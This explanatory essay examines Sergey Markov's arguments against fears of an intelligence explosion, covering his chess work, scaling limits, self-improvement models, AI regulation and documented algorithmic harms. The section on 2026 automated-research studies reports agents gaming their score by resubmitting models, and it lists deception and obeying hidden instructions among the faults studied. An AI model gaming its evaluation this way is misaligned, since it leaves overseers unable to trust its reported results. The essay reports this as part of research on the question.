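# Sergey Markov on artificial intelligence and the fear of AI catastrophe

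## Who Sergey Markov is, what he writes and who reads it

Sergey Markov is a Russian specialist in artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning who directs AI development at Sberbank, the country's largest bank. He wrote the chess program SmarThink and founded the popular-science site XX2 ВЕК ("22nd century"). He also wrote the book *Охота на электроовец* (roughly "Hunting Electric Sheep"), whose title alludes to Philip K. Dick's novel about androids. In Russian-language debate he argues against the fear of an AI catastrophe. In *Эпоха разумных систем*, a December 2025 interview with Zhanna Komarova in the Belarusian science journal Наука и инновации, he said that a runaway superintelligence will not happen, that the real risks of AI lie in ordinary automated decisions, and that deliberately slowing the technology would itself be dangerous.

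In the dispute over AI catastrophe, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. A superintelligence is an AI system far better than people at almost every intellectual task. An intelligence explosion is a scenario in which AI improves AI ever faster and quickly produces a superintelligence. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

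Markov describes the intelligence explosion as not only fast but also producing a superintelligence beyond human control. A person could believe in the speed without the loss of control, or the reverse. He groups this scenario with the plot of the *Terminator* films and regards both with irony, though he also told Komarova that nobody should treat such forecasts lightly or just let events take their course.

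### SmarThink and the Botvinnik-Markoff extension

By the autumn of 2002 Markov was announcing versions of SmarThink on the Computer Chess Club, an internet forum for chess programmers, where he signed himself Sergei Markoff. He was still releasing new versions in January 2018. SmarThink is a chess engine, the part of a chess program that chooses the moves. An engine searches by trying out moves and replies, and evaluates each resulting position with a formula that gives it a score. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *SmarThink* entry, Markov built a lot of chess knowledge into the part that guides the search, and the engine has an aggressive style. For the last version he also did a lot of tuning, adjusting the numbers in both the search and the evaluation.

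SmarThink won the Russian computer chess championship in 2004 and the championship of the Commonwealth of Independent States, an association of former Soviet republics, in 2005. It came third at the 2008 Commonwealth championship in Moscow, behind WildCat and Strelka.

The technique named after him dates from October 2003. A chess engine usually cannot search a game to its end, so it stops at some depth and scores the position there. It ignores a disaster one move past that depth, and may even sacrifice pieces to delay a disaster until it falls past that depth. Chess programmers call this the horizon problem. The general remedy in the University of Vermont's *The horizon problem* is to search volatile positions further than quiet ones, but the programmer must still decide which positions are volatile.

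Markov's answer was to look for threats that persist. The engine simulates the player to move skipping a turn, and treats the move the opponent would then make as the threat. If the same threat appears again two plies later (a ply is a move by one player), neither of the moves in between has dealt with it, so the engine classes it as serious and searches deeper. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Botvinnik-Markoff Extension* entry, the idea was inspired by Mikhail Botvinnik, the Soviet world champion who later worked on his own chess program, Pioneer. Botvinnik wanted a program to find the targets worth attacking or defending and then analyse the paths pieces could take to reach them.

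Other programmers took up the idea at once and were still discussing it years later. Tord Romstad, later one of the creators of the leading engine Stockfish, posted about a test match with the extension the day after Markov proposed it. When Don Dailey returned to the subject in 2010 in *Botvinnik Markov revisited*, a participant reduced the rule to one line of code, which compares the target of the current threat with the target two plies earlier, but warned that there was a lot more to it.

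Not everybody thinks Botvinnik's name belongs on Markov's rule. Sherwin (2021), in *Computers, Chess and Long-Range Planning, by Michail M. Botvinnik*, read Botvinnik as looking for pairs of quiet moves that make a threat only in combination. An engine that waits for a threat to repeat will not find those pairs. This is a fair objection to the name, but it doesn't make the rule any less useful.

### From chess to Sberbank

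The Chessprogramming wiki's *Sergei Markoff* entry first listed him as the owner of Genesis, a software company working on "intellectual" IT products and data mining. A revision from June 2019 or later lists him instead as the leader of a Sberbank group that built machine-learning systems for the bank, especially in speech technology. By the 2025 interview, he was running research on the bank's most advanced neural networks.

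The flagship is GigaChat, a chat service that runs on large language models. These are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue it, then trained further to answer and to act. Markov told Наука и инновации that Sberbank trains these models from scratch on data its own teams collected and prepared. The bank has also built GigaCode for programmers, GigaCheck for detecting machine-generated content, and the SymFormer models for music.

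The Kandinsky image models began as a response to OpenAI's DALL-E, a model announced in 2021 that draws images from written descriptions. Markov's colleagues first built a small model, ruDALL-E Malevich, then ruDALL-E Kandinsky, and kept the second painter's name for the family that grew out of it, which now also covers video and three-dimensional objects. A related model, Malvina, edits existing pictures on written instructions. Markov says that Sberbank was first to do this while leaving the rest of the image, faces included, unchanged, and that it remains among the leaders by several measures, which he does not name.

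Markov thinks the contest in AI is largely over who can build an organisation that produces good models, with the right hardware, staff structure and research culture, and much less over who has the best design for any one model. He calls the bank's goal an "innovation machine", which would replace reliance on gifted individuals with something closer to a production line. The obstacles he lists are a worldwide shortage of computing power, the concentration of the electronics industry in a few hands, and tightening Western export controls.

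This job gives him a stake in the argument about risk. A general slowdown of AI, or a demanding law, would cost his employer money and make it harder for the company to catch up. This matters mostly where he writes about policy. He speaks from daily practice about how the models work and what it takes to train them, so that part of his case deserves more initial trust.

### How he explains AI, and to whom

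Markov has had several audiences. For the chess programmers he wrote in the shorthand of the trade. XX2 ВЕК is for people who follow science without working in it. Inside Sberbank, members of his team help to design and teach courses at SberUniversity, the bank's own training institution, which retrains its staff. At the close of the interview he turned to the young, urging them to experiment, start projects of their own and ignore anyone who tells them that something is impossible. (He had himself called the intelligence explosion unrealisable a few answers earlier, although he was plainly talking to the young about careers.)

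Markov uses everyday comparisons when he explains AI to a general audience. His explanation of agents is typical. A generative model, he says, usually takes a request and produces a picture or text in one go. An agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over many steps and uses outside tools. To make one, developers train the model to include special commands in its text, which other software carries out. They usually also add some form of long-term memory. Markov says a system that already produces fluent text needs tools for the same reason a person does, who can try to multiply two five-digit numbers mentally but normally reaches for a pen or a calculator.

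Markov mentions calculators again when he talks about schools. His mathematics teacher used to warn the class that they would not have one in their pockets. He thinks teachers who respond to generative AI only by banning it are repeating her mistake, and that they should teach students to use it well.

Markov also argues partly through comparisons. In his last answer he likens technology to a hammer, which can drive nails, build a house or break somebody's skull, depending entirely on the person holding it. The comparison suits a face-recognition gate or a program that screens loan applications. It suits agents less well, because he has just explained that they plan, choose intermediate steps and act on other systems, and a hammer does none of this. People who worry about superintelligence are concerned with precisely the cases in which a system does something its user did not intend, and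 the comparison leaves those cases out.

### The quarrel with AI "winters"

Writers on AI often divide its history into springs, when money and excitement grow, and winters, when both decline. The Novosibirsk philosopher Сторожук (2021), for instance, distinguished a first spring, a second spring and a winter of stagnation in *Искусственный интеллект*. Markov regards this scheme with some irony. He told Наука и инновации that research was often very active in periods now seen as failures.

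His main example is the 1970s, which many writers treat as the classic AI winter. In that decade, he says, researchers created the first convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small filters across every part of an image and which later led to the deep-learning revolution. Others made serious advances in pattern recognition, especially in getting machines to read text. He gives particular credit to SRI, the Stanford Research Institute in California, where a team built on the success of the MINOS research programme and achieved results in speech recognition, dialogue understanding and robot control that were advanced for their time. He also dates the first multi-agent systems, in which several programs work on a problem together, to the 1970s, so he sees today's agents as an old idea that language models have revived.

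Markov's examples are accurate, though several date from near the start or end of the 1970s. Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, published the neocognitron in Japanese in 1979 and in English in 1980. It is usually named as the first convolutional network. MINOS dates from the 1960s, which fits Markov's wording, since he treats it as the success that the SRI team built on. SRI developed its best-known robot, Shakey, from 1966 to 1972.

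The examples show only that good research was done in the same years that funders pulled back, in SRI's case in the same building. The US Defense Department's research agency paid for the robot Shakey and for a large programme on speech understanding in which SRI took part. It stopped funding Shakey in 1972 and let the speech programme lapse in 1976. In Britain, James Lighthill's critical 1973 report to the Science Research Council led to deep cuts in university AI. Fukushima's network is little evidence of how much the cuts hurt, because he worked for a broadcaster in Japan, where American and British cuts didn't affect him.

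Markov accepts the word "winter" only in the sense that society turned its attention to other things, but that is most of what people mean by it. The remaining disagreement is over how much progress a field loses without attention and money. A list of achievements cannot settle this, because nobody knows what the same laboratories would have done with steady support.

Markov bases his forecast both on history and on AI already being part of daily life. Great numbers of people use ChatGPT, DeepSeek or GigaChat every day, and machine learning also runs unnoticed behind every web search, smartphone photograph and voice interface. He therefore considers a worldwide halt hardly realistic, though he says some overvaluation is likely and market corrections in one area or another are probably unavoidable. Later in the interview he goes further and calls a new AI winter impossible, for the same reason.

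The late 1980s are a harder case for Markov than the 1970s, and he does not mention them. By then companies were using expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to jobs such as configuring computer orders, and a market had developed for specialised machines to run them. That market collapsed in 1987 and a second AI winter followed, so practical use did not protect the field, even though some of the programs went on doing useful work. Markov could rightly reply that today's AI reaches almost anyone with a phone, whereas expert systems had corporate customers. Such wide use makes it very hard to imagine people abandoning the technology, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of improvement, because a company can keep running its existing models while investment in better ones dries up. "Impossible" is therefore too strong, but the milder version of the forecast looks sound,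 and progress has not stopped in the year since the interview.

He is more careful about particulars. Komarova asked him whether the transformer, the neural-network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies today's language models, was the last design on the way to general AI. He replied that an updated version or a different family of designs might replace it, but that he would be wary of predicting which would happen within five years. He offered no date for AGI. He picked only robotics for radical change in the next three to five years, because new models combine language, vision and physical action, and developers can for the first time see a path to general-purpose robots. He expects that factories will still need people to set the tasks, watch over the machines and correct the production plans.

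## Markov's case that an intelligence explosion cannot happen

Markov expects AI models to keep getting smarter and rules out only an intelligence explosion, which he called unrealisable and a slightly "unscientific fiction" in Наука и инновации. Komarova had asked him only whether developers would reach a limit once training a single model cost as much as a small country's GDP. Most of his answer is therefore about scaling, improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). He moves from the limits of scaling to the impossibility of an explosion in a few sentences, citing "quite objective reasons" without explaining which limits would prevent it.

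### Curves, electricity and data

Markov begins by arguing that the exponential curves people draw of AI's growth often mean nothing. He gives the example of parameter counts, since a model with many parameters will still perform badly if developers train it too briefly or on too little data. DeepMind showed this in 2022, when its Chinchilla model beat its earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but had trained on less than a quarter as much text. Markov's point is sound, but it applies only to charts of models' size, not to charts of what they can do.

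He says real growth depends on physics and engineering. His first example is electricity, since nobody can expand the power supply as fast as developers now expand the computing budgets for training. He gives no figures, but the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, while world electricity generation grows by a few per cent.

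Markov calls this limit an engineering problem that people will probably overcome. He points to neuromorphic chips, which imitate nerve cells and might use orders of magnitude less energy, and adds that the human brain runs on only 20 watts. That comparison is in tension with his conclusion, because a 100-megawatt data centre would have enough power for five million human minds if engineers matched the brain's energy efficiency.

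Markov thinks developers may also soon run short of data, because the world's stock of digitised text and images is growing quickly but more slowly than computing power. He lists several ways round this. Models can write synthetic data for other models to learn from. Developers can put the training material in a better order, as a school curriculum does, or train a model to remove noise added to a text instead of predicting its next word. They can also have several agents work on a problem together. He therefore expects the returns from adding chips and text to shrink without a sharp break, as models keep improving by other means.

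Every item on that list is a better method rather than a bigger machine. Markov is counting on researchers to keep finding such methods, and people who expect an intelligence explosion are asking what happens when AI systems find them instead. A shortage of electricity or text doesn't resolve that question, and it may even strengthen the incentive to automate the search.

### How far away the physical limits are

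Markov then turns to barriers that nobody could pass without revising all of physics: Bremermann's limit (which he says survives in modern form as the Margolus–Levitin theorem), Landauer's principle and algorithmic complexity. He concludes from these that nobody can increase a system's intellectual power to infinity. He doesn't give the numbers, though his argument depends on them.

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

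The Margolus–Levitin theorem of 1998 limits how fast a physical system can compute. A system with average energy E above its lowest state can pass through at most 4E/h fully distinguishable states a second, where h is Planck's constant, so one joule allows about 6 × 10³³ elementary steps a second. Hans Bremermann had reached a similar limit in the 1960s by dividing the energy equivalent of a computer's mass, mc², by h. His result is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram, a quarter of the number of steps the later formula gives for the same energy. No practical machine could devote its entire mass to computing, so engineers will meet other obstacles long before this limit.

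Landauer's principle is the most useful of these for comparing machines with people. At 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erasure, the brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations a second were more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, with estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ also plausible.

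These units are different, so one figure can't simply be divided by the other. A floating-point operation works on numbers many bits long, and an ordinary chip erases many bits in performing it. Even if each operation erased ten thousand bits, Landauer's principle would still allow 7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on 20 watts, 700 times Carlsmith's central figure, and a data centre has far more than 20 watts. The principle also sets no minimum energy for steps that erase nothing, so a reversible computer could in theory do better.

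Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, estimated in *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) that "effective compute" could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Effective compute is a measure of AI progress that counts better software as if it were extra hardware. The estimate is very rough, but even if it were too high by a factor of a trillion, there would still be room for a great deal of growth.

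Markov has a better argument from algorithmic complexity, because raw operations are not the same as intelligence. The computation that some problems require grows much faster than their size. He mentions a mild case himself. In a standard transformer, doubling the length of the text quadruples the work of self-attention, the step that relates each word to all the others. In harder cases, a vast increase in computing power improves the answer only slightly.

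Chess, Markov's own field, shows how little this settles. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for the whole age of the Earth, would process only about 10⁹² bits, so no machine will ever play by working through every game. IBM's Deep Blue still beat the world champion in 1997, and today's engines easily beat any human, because they search selectively, as Markov's extension helped SmarThink to do. Chess has fixed rules and instant feedback, so we can't infer from it how far AI might surpass people in physics or politics. But it does show that a machine can perform well above the best human on a problem far too large to solve perfectly.

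Markov's physics is right, but it rules out only infinite intelligence. A superintelligence would just have to be far better than people at almost everything. To rule that out on physical grounds, Markov would have to show that human ability is close to the physical limit, and these figures give no reason to think it is.

### The feedback model

A distant physical limit doesn't mean that anyone will approach it quickly. Markov could set aside physics and argue from diminishing returns that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so self-improving AI would slow down rather than accelerate. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this possibility in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They held hardware constant, which avoids most objections about chips and electricity, and asked whether software improvements alone could speed up further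 improvements.

The scenario starts with an AI system that can do every task in AI research. Its owner could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. These automated researchers improve the software, and the improved software makes them more productive. But they also use up the easiest discoveries first, which makes later ones harder to find.

The balance depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. To double software quality once, the total research ever done has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

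| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for 20 doublings (a millionfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 48 months | about a million years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | about 8 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6 months | about 3.4 years |

Returns diminish in every row, including the last. Markov is right that diminishing returns exist, but whether they prevent an explosion depends on whether r is above or below 1, and he doesn't estimate r. The physical limits he cites do belong in the model. With r = 2 and no ceiling, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, which is absurd, so r must fall at some point. If r falls only after a millionfold gain, that is too late to prevent an explosion.

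To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared the pace of software progress with the growth of research effort. One analysis of large language models found that the computing needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range 5 to 14 months). Another found that the cost of running a model of given quality halved about every 3.6 months, though part of that came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of about six months. This would put r above 1 if research effort took longer than six months to double, and they concluded that it probably did. They also thought that measuring efficiency missed much of the progress, since developers had taught models to do entirely new things.

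Their comparison with algorithms outside AI gives less support for an explosion. In one survey, close to half of the algorithm families had hardly become more efficient in several decades. If advanced AI comes from a quite different design, which Markov thinks possible, the recent record of language models may be a poor guide to r.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a wide range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6 with 1.2 in the middle. They also varied the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would be compressed into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would be. These are careful guesses, and the range for r includes values at which progress fizzles out. The estimates fall far short of showing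 that an explosion will happen, but calling one "unrealisable" would require near certainty that r is below 1.

The best objection to these estimates is that AI researchers learn mostly by training models and seeing what happens, which takes chips and time. A million automated researchers sharing the same computers might achieve little more than a thousand would. During the years covered by Eth and Davidson's data, companies were adding chips as well as people. If half the progress credited to the people came from the chips, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6 with hardware held constant. The second doubling would then take 19 months instead of 10.7, and the explosion would never start.

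Eth and Davidson accept that a fixed supply of computing power would limit the number of experiments, and that training each new generation of models could take months. They expect both obstacles to slow progress but not stop it, because better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments and training runs need. This reply has some force, but it depends on automated researchers being good at choosing which experiments to run, since they won't have enough computing power to run them all.

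### AI doing AI research in 2026

Since Markov gave his interview, researchers have begun to measure parts of this loop. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each one on a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and shared the scores so the others could build on them.

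The agents reduced all ten faults. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They proposed ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, passing it after 6.4 hours on average. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

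The contest was lopsided, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea and could not revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably played some part. But trying 150 things within two days is a real advantage of automated research, and the agents cost only about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

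Another experiment comes close to the scenario Markov dismissed. Chen and colleagues assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested over 50 solutions and brought Opus to 65% on an audit of the ten faults. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. So an AI system can already do useful work on training a stronger one. But Sonnet was improving Opus's behaviour, not its intelligence, and could only create training data, not invent training methods.

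In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the agents had done similarly well on a single problem, which was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Anthropic reported that after 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents had recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision normally loses.

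Both studies gave the agents a score to raise and a quick way to check it, but much AI research has neither. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only after a model has worked for days, making each experiment long and expensive. This is the bottleneck the sceptics describe, though Chen and colleagues expect it to hold back alignment research more than capability research, where feedback is easier to get. They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model to try for a luckier score.

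When there is no score to raise, a researcher has to judge which ideas deserve the effort. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals on which experienced researchers had expressed a strong preference. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from chance, including some that led on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so the ranking of the models means little. The gap between the best model and people is more informative, though Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs that addressed different questions.

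*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested the same ability in a different way. It gave six language models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models usually found the right topics but rarely the specific approaches that scientists went on to take. Agreement with human scientists is an imperfect measure, because a brilliant and original proposal would also fail to match. But experts who rated proposals without knowing who had written them gave the lowest marks to the ideas that no human paper shared, so brilliance probably doesn't explain the mismatches.

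These results support a more modest version of Markov's claim. At the end of 2026, AI systems can outwork people on research problems with a clear score but are still poor at choosing problems and approaches. In the feedback model, that weakness wastes scarce experiments. But it is a limitation of present models rather than a law of nature like Landauer's principle, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

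Developers already report that AI has a substantial effect on their own work. OpenAI said in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted in ptd, 2026, *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*). The threshold is a boost, relative to 2024, equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable engineer as an assistant, which is roughly like doubling the staff. This speeds up research, but people still direct the work, and an intelligence explosion would require the gains to keep multiplying without depending on human direction.

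Some of the people building these systems expect AI research to be fully automated soon. In forecasts collected by Lermen (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts a fully automated research system by 2028, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of that year. Both work for companies that benefit when investors believe these forecasts, just as Markov works for one that would suffer from a slowdown. If they are right about the date, researchers will be able to measure r directly within a few years by checking whether each improvement arrives faster than the one before.

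## The harms Markov considers real, and how he would regulate AI

Markov gave Наука и инновации three examples of automated decisions that he thinks deserve more worry than a runaway superintelligence: face-recognition systems that work badly for some groups, an accounting system that made British post office workers look like thieves, and a bank that refuses a loan because somebody mistyped the customer's date of birth. The loan refusal is hypothetical, though he calls it quite likely, and the other two cases are well documented.

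### Face recognition

Markov cites a study by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab, which found that commercial systems did well on light-skinned faces, much worse on dark-skinned ones, and worse on women than on men. He says that if companies put such systems into payment terminals, airport check-in or loan machines, a large social group would constantly lose time or access.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three systems on photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The set contained more than 1,200 images, according to MIT News, and a dermatologic surgeon helped code them on a six-point scale of skin tone. The table gives the percentage of faces that each system assigned to the wrong sex.

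| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.7 | 34.5 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

For women with the darkest skin, two of the systems were wrong more than 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The systems in this study only classified faces as male or female. An airport gate has to check whether two pictures show the same person, and the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms on that kind of task in 2019. Many of them confused two different people 10 to 100 times more often in some groups than in others. Failures to recognise the right person, which would lock out Markov's customer, varied much less between groups. The more serious danger is therefore a false match, which can let a stranger into an account or lead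 police to the wrong person. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a black man, after a false match.

Markov blames unbalanced training data. *Gender Shades* found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two widely used sets of test photographs, but it couldn't prove the cause because the companies kept their training data secret. Later results support him. Microsoft broadened its training data, and when Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, its system's error rate for darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5%. IBM and Face++ improved too. Amazon's system, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, which suggests that companies fix errors that someone has publicly measured.

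The problem hasn't gone away. In December 2025, Britain's Home Office released test results for a system that police used to search their photographs. At one setting, the system returned false matches in 0.04% of searches for white people and 5.5% of searches for black people.

### The Post Office

Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, calculated how much cash each British post office branch should hold. If a bug made that figure too high, the branch appeared to be short of money. In 2015, a clerk at Dalmellington in Scotland pressed a key repeatedly on a screen that seemed stuck, and Horizon recorded an £8,000 cash transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. The Post Office demanded such sums from the sub-postmasters, who ran the branches under contract. It also prosecuted many of them itself, for theft or false accounting.

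Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data. The accused had no access to the system's internal records, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. In 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

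The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a former High Court judge, held 226 days of hearings and heard 298 witnesses, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry’s Report*. The inquiry published that first volume, on the human cost and on compensation, in July 2025. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reported its conclusion that senior managers ought to have realised the system was unreliable but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Markov mentions one confirmed suicide, but Newsio's *Post Office scandal inquiry lays bare a second injustice* (2025) reports that 13 people are believed to have killed themselves. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), the chairman was still reporting on the remainder of his work. The police are waiting for the remainder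 before they recommend any charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

Horizon was not AI, since programmers wrote its rules by hand and it learned nothing from data. Markov uses it as an example of algorithms in decision-making generally, and it fits because the bugs ruined people only once the Post Office refused to doubt its computer and the courts accepted its position. An institution could do the same with AI, and more easily, since engineers can trace an error in an accounting program but often can't explain why a neural network gave a particular answer. The case also supports Markov's view that the use of a system matters more than the technology inside it, because a law confined to AI would not have helped any of the sub-postmasters.

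### The refused loan

A bank may refuse a customer a loan because it entered the wrong date of birth, and the customer may never learn why. Markov says commercial secrecy protects the scoring system, so the customer cannot inspect it or check that it works. He compares the effect on a person's life to that of a court verdict, but a defendant can see the evidence, get a lawyer and argue back. He says there are no "digital lawyers" yet to help people whom an algorithm has wronged.

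He somewhat overstates how helpless the customer is. Russia's personal data law already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal consequences. A company generally needs the person's written consent, must explain how it reaches the decision, and must consider an objection within 30 days. In practice a bank can collect the consent along with the other paperwork, and the bank itself handles any objection. European law is stronger. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman who was denied a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation of how the company had used her data. A company that claims trade secrecy must let a court or regulator assess the claim.

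Markov proposes four remedies: criteria for acceptable errors fixed in advance, transparent algorithms, checks on the data, and a system for appealing against automated decisions. He takes transport as his model, where self-driving systems go through stricter certification than ordinary vehicles. The proposals are sensible, except that he wants the criteria to exclude "the very possibility" of any error, a standard no statistical model can meet. A maximum error rate for each group of users would be achievable, and it would have caught the failures Buolamwini found. For the loan, a data check or an appeal would help more than publishing the algorithm, because the algorithm may be working perfectly on a wrong date.

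Russian officials have since taken up the idea of appeals. A draft law from March 2026 would have required companies to tell people about automated decisions affecting their rights. According to KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), it would also have let people appeal, before going to court, against decisions by public authorities and organisations with state participation. That wording could have covered Sberbank, in which the state holds just over half the shares, but not a private bank. Lawyers' summaries of the law that parliament passed in July mention no such right.

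Prosecutors have noticed the gap. Литвинов (2026) reports in *В Генпрокуратуре указали на разрыв между регулированием ИИ и практикой* that Oleg Kipkaev of the Prosecutor General's Office said in September that an employee who merely presses "confirm" has not really made the decision. Kipkaev wants investigators to be able to reconstruct what data went in, what came out and what the employee then did, without the company revealing its code, which would largely solve the problem of commercial secrecy. In October the parliamentary deputy Anton Gorelkin proposed a right to human review of AI decisions within 30 days. RT's *Депутат Горелкин предложил защитить россиян от решений, принятых ИИ* (2026) lists loan applications among the cases he considers most important.

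### The case against a single AI law

Komarova suggested in her question that AI is a tool comparable to "matrix multiplication", the arithmetic that neural networks mostly consist of. Markov said a "law for regulating matrix multiplication" would sound ridiculous, though he admitted that the analogy is not very exact. AI is used in medicine, finance and transport, each with its own dangers, so he thinks each needs its own rules.

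He also thinks many proposals for regulating AI are naive about how the technology works. He says Photoshop would never have appeared if its makers had been required to prevent every illegal or offensive picture, and that people can draw the same things with a pencil or paint them on a fence. He adds that regulators are a threat if they slow AI down.

The Photoshop example works well against a demand for perfect safeguards, but less well against narrower requirements. Photoshop has blocked users from opening images of many banknotes since 2003, and it has still sold well. An image model can also produce thousands of convincing fakes for someone who cannot draw, whereas someone with a pencil has to draw each one.

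The matrix comparison has a similar weakness. Data protection law governs how hospitals, banks and shops store information, and few people find such a broad law absurd. A general law can also set different duties for different uses, as the European one does.

### Four approaches, a year later

Markov distinguishes American, European, Chinese and Russian approaches to regulating AI. His list omits some countries, such as Kazakhstan, whose president signed a single AI law in November 2025, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law “On Artificial Intelligence”* (2025).

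**United States.** Markov says the country has no single AI law and relies on standards for particular fields, with some state legislation. There is still no general federal law. An executive order of June 2026 set up government review of advanced models before release, but Mintz's *AI* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary. States have begun to regulate the most powerful models regardless of how they are used. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) explains that the Illinois law's heaviest duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million.

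Markov calls the European Union's AI Act a gigantic document that experts consider catastrophic for developers. He says language models would never appear if their makers obeyed all of it. According to him, Europe therefore makes special exceptions for companies such as the French developer Mistral and uses the law against foreigners.

The duties are lighter than this suggests. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, inform companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Mistral is not exempt. The Act excuses freely licensed open models from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic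 risk, which helps Mistral and any American or Chinese company that releases models on the same terms equally. Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, and all four have kept releasing models.

Markov has more of a point when he calls the Act half-baked. The European Commission proposed delaying parts of it in November 2025, and Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reported in August that the first major amendment had come into force. The delayed parts class credit scoring and many uses of face recognition as high-risk, and require accuracy testing, data checks, record-keeping and human oversight. People will also be able to demand an explanation of certain decisions. These provisions are close to Markov's own list of remedies, although this is the law he likes least.

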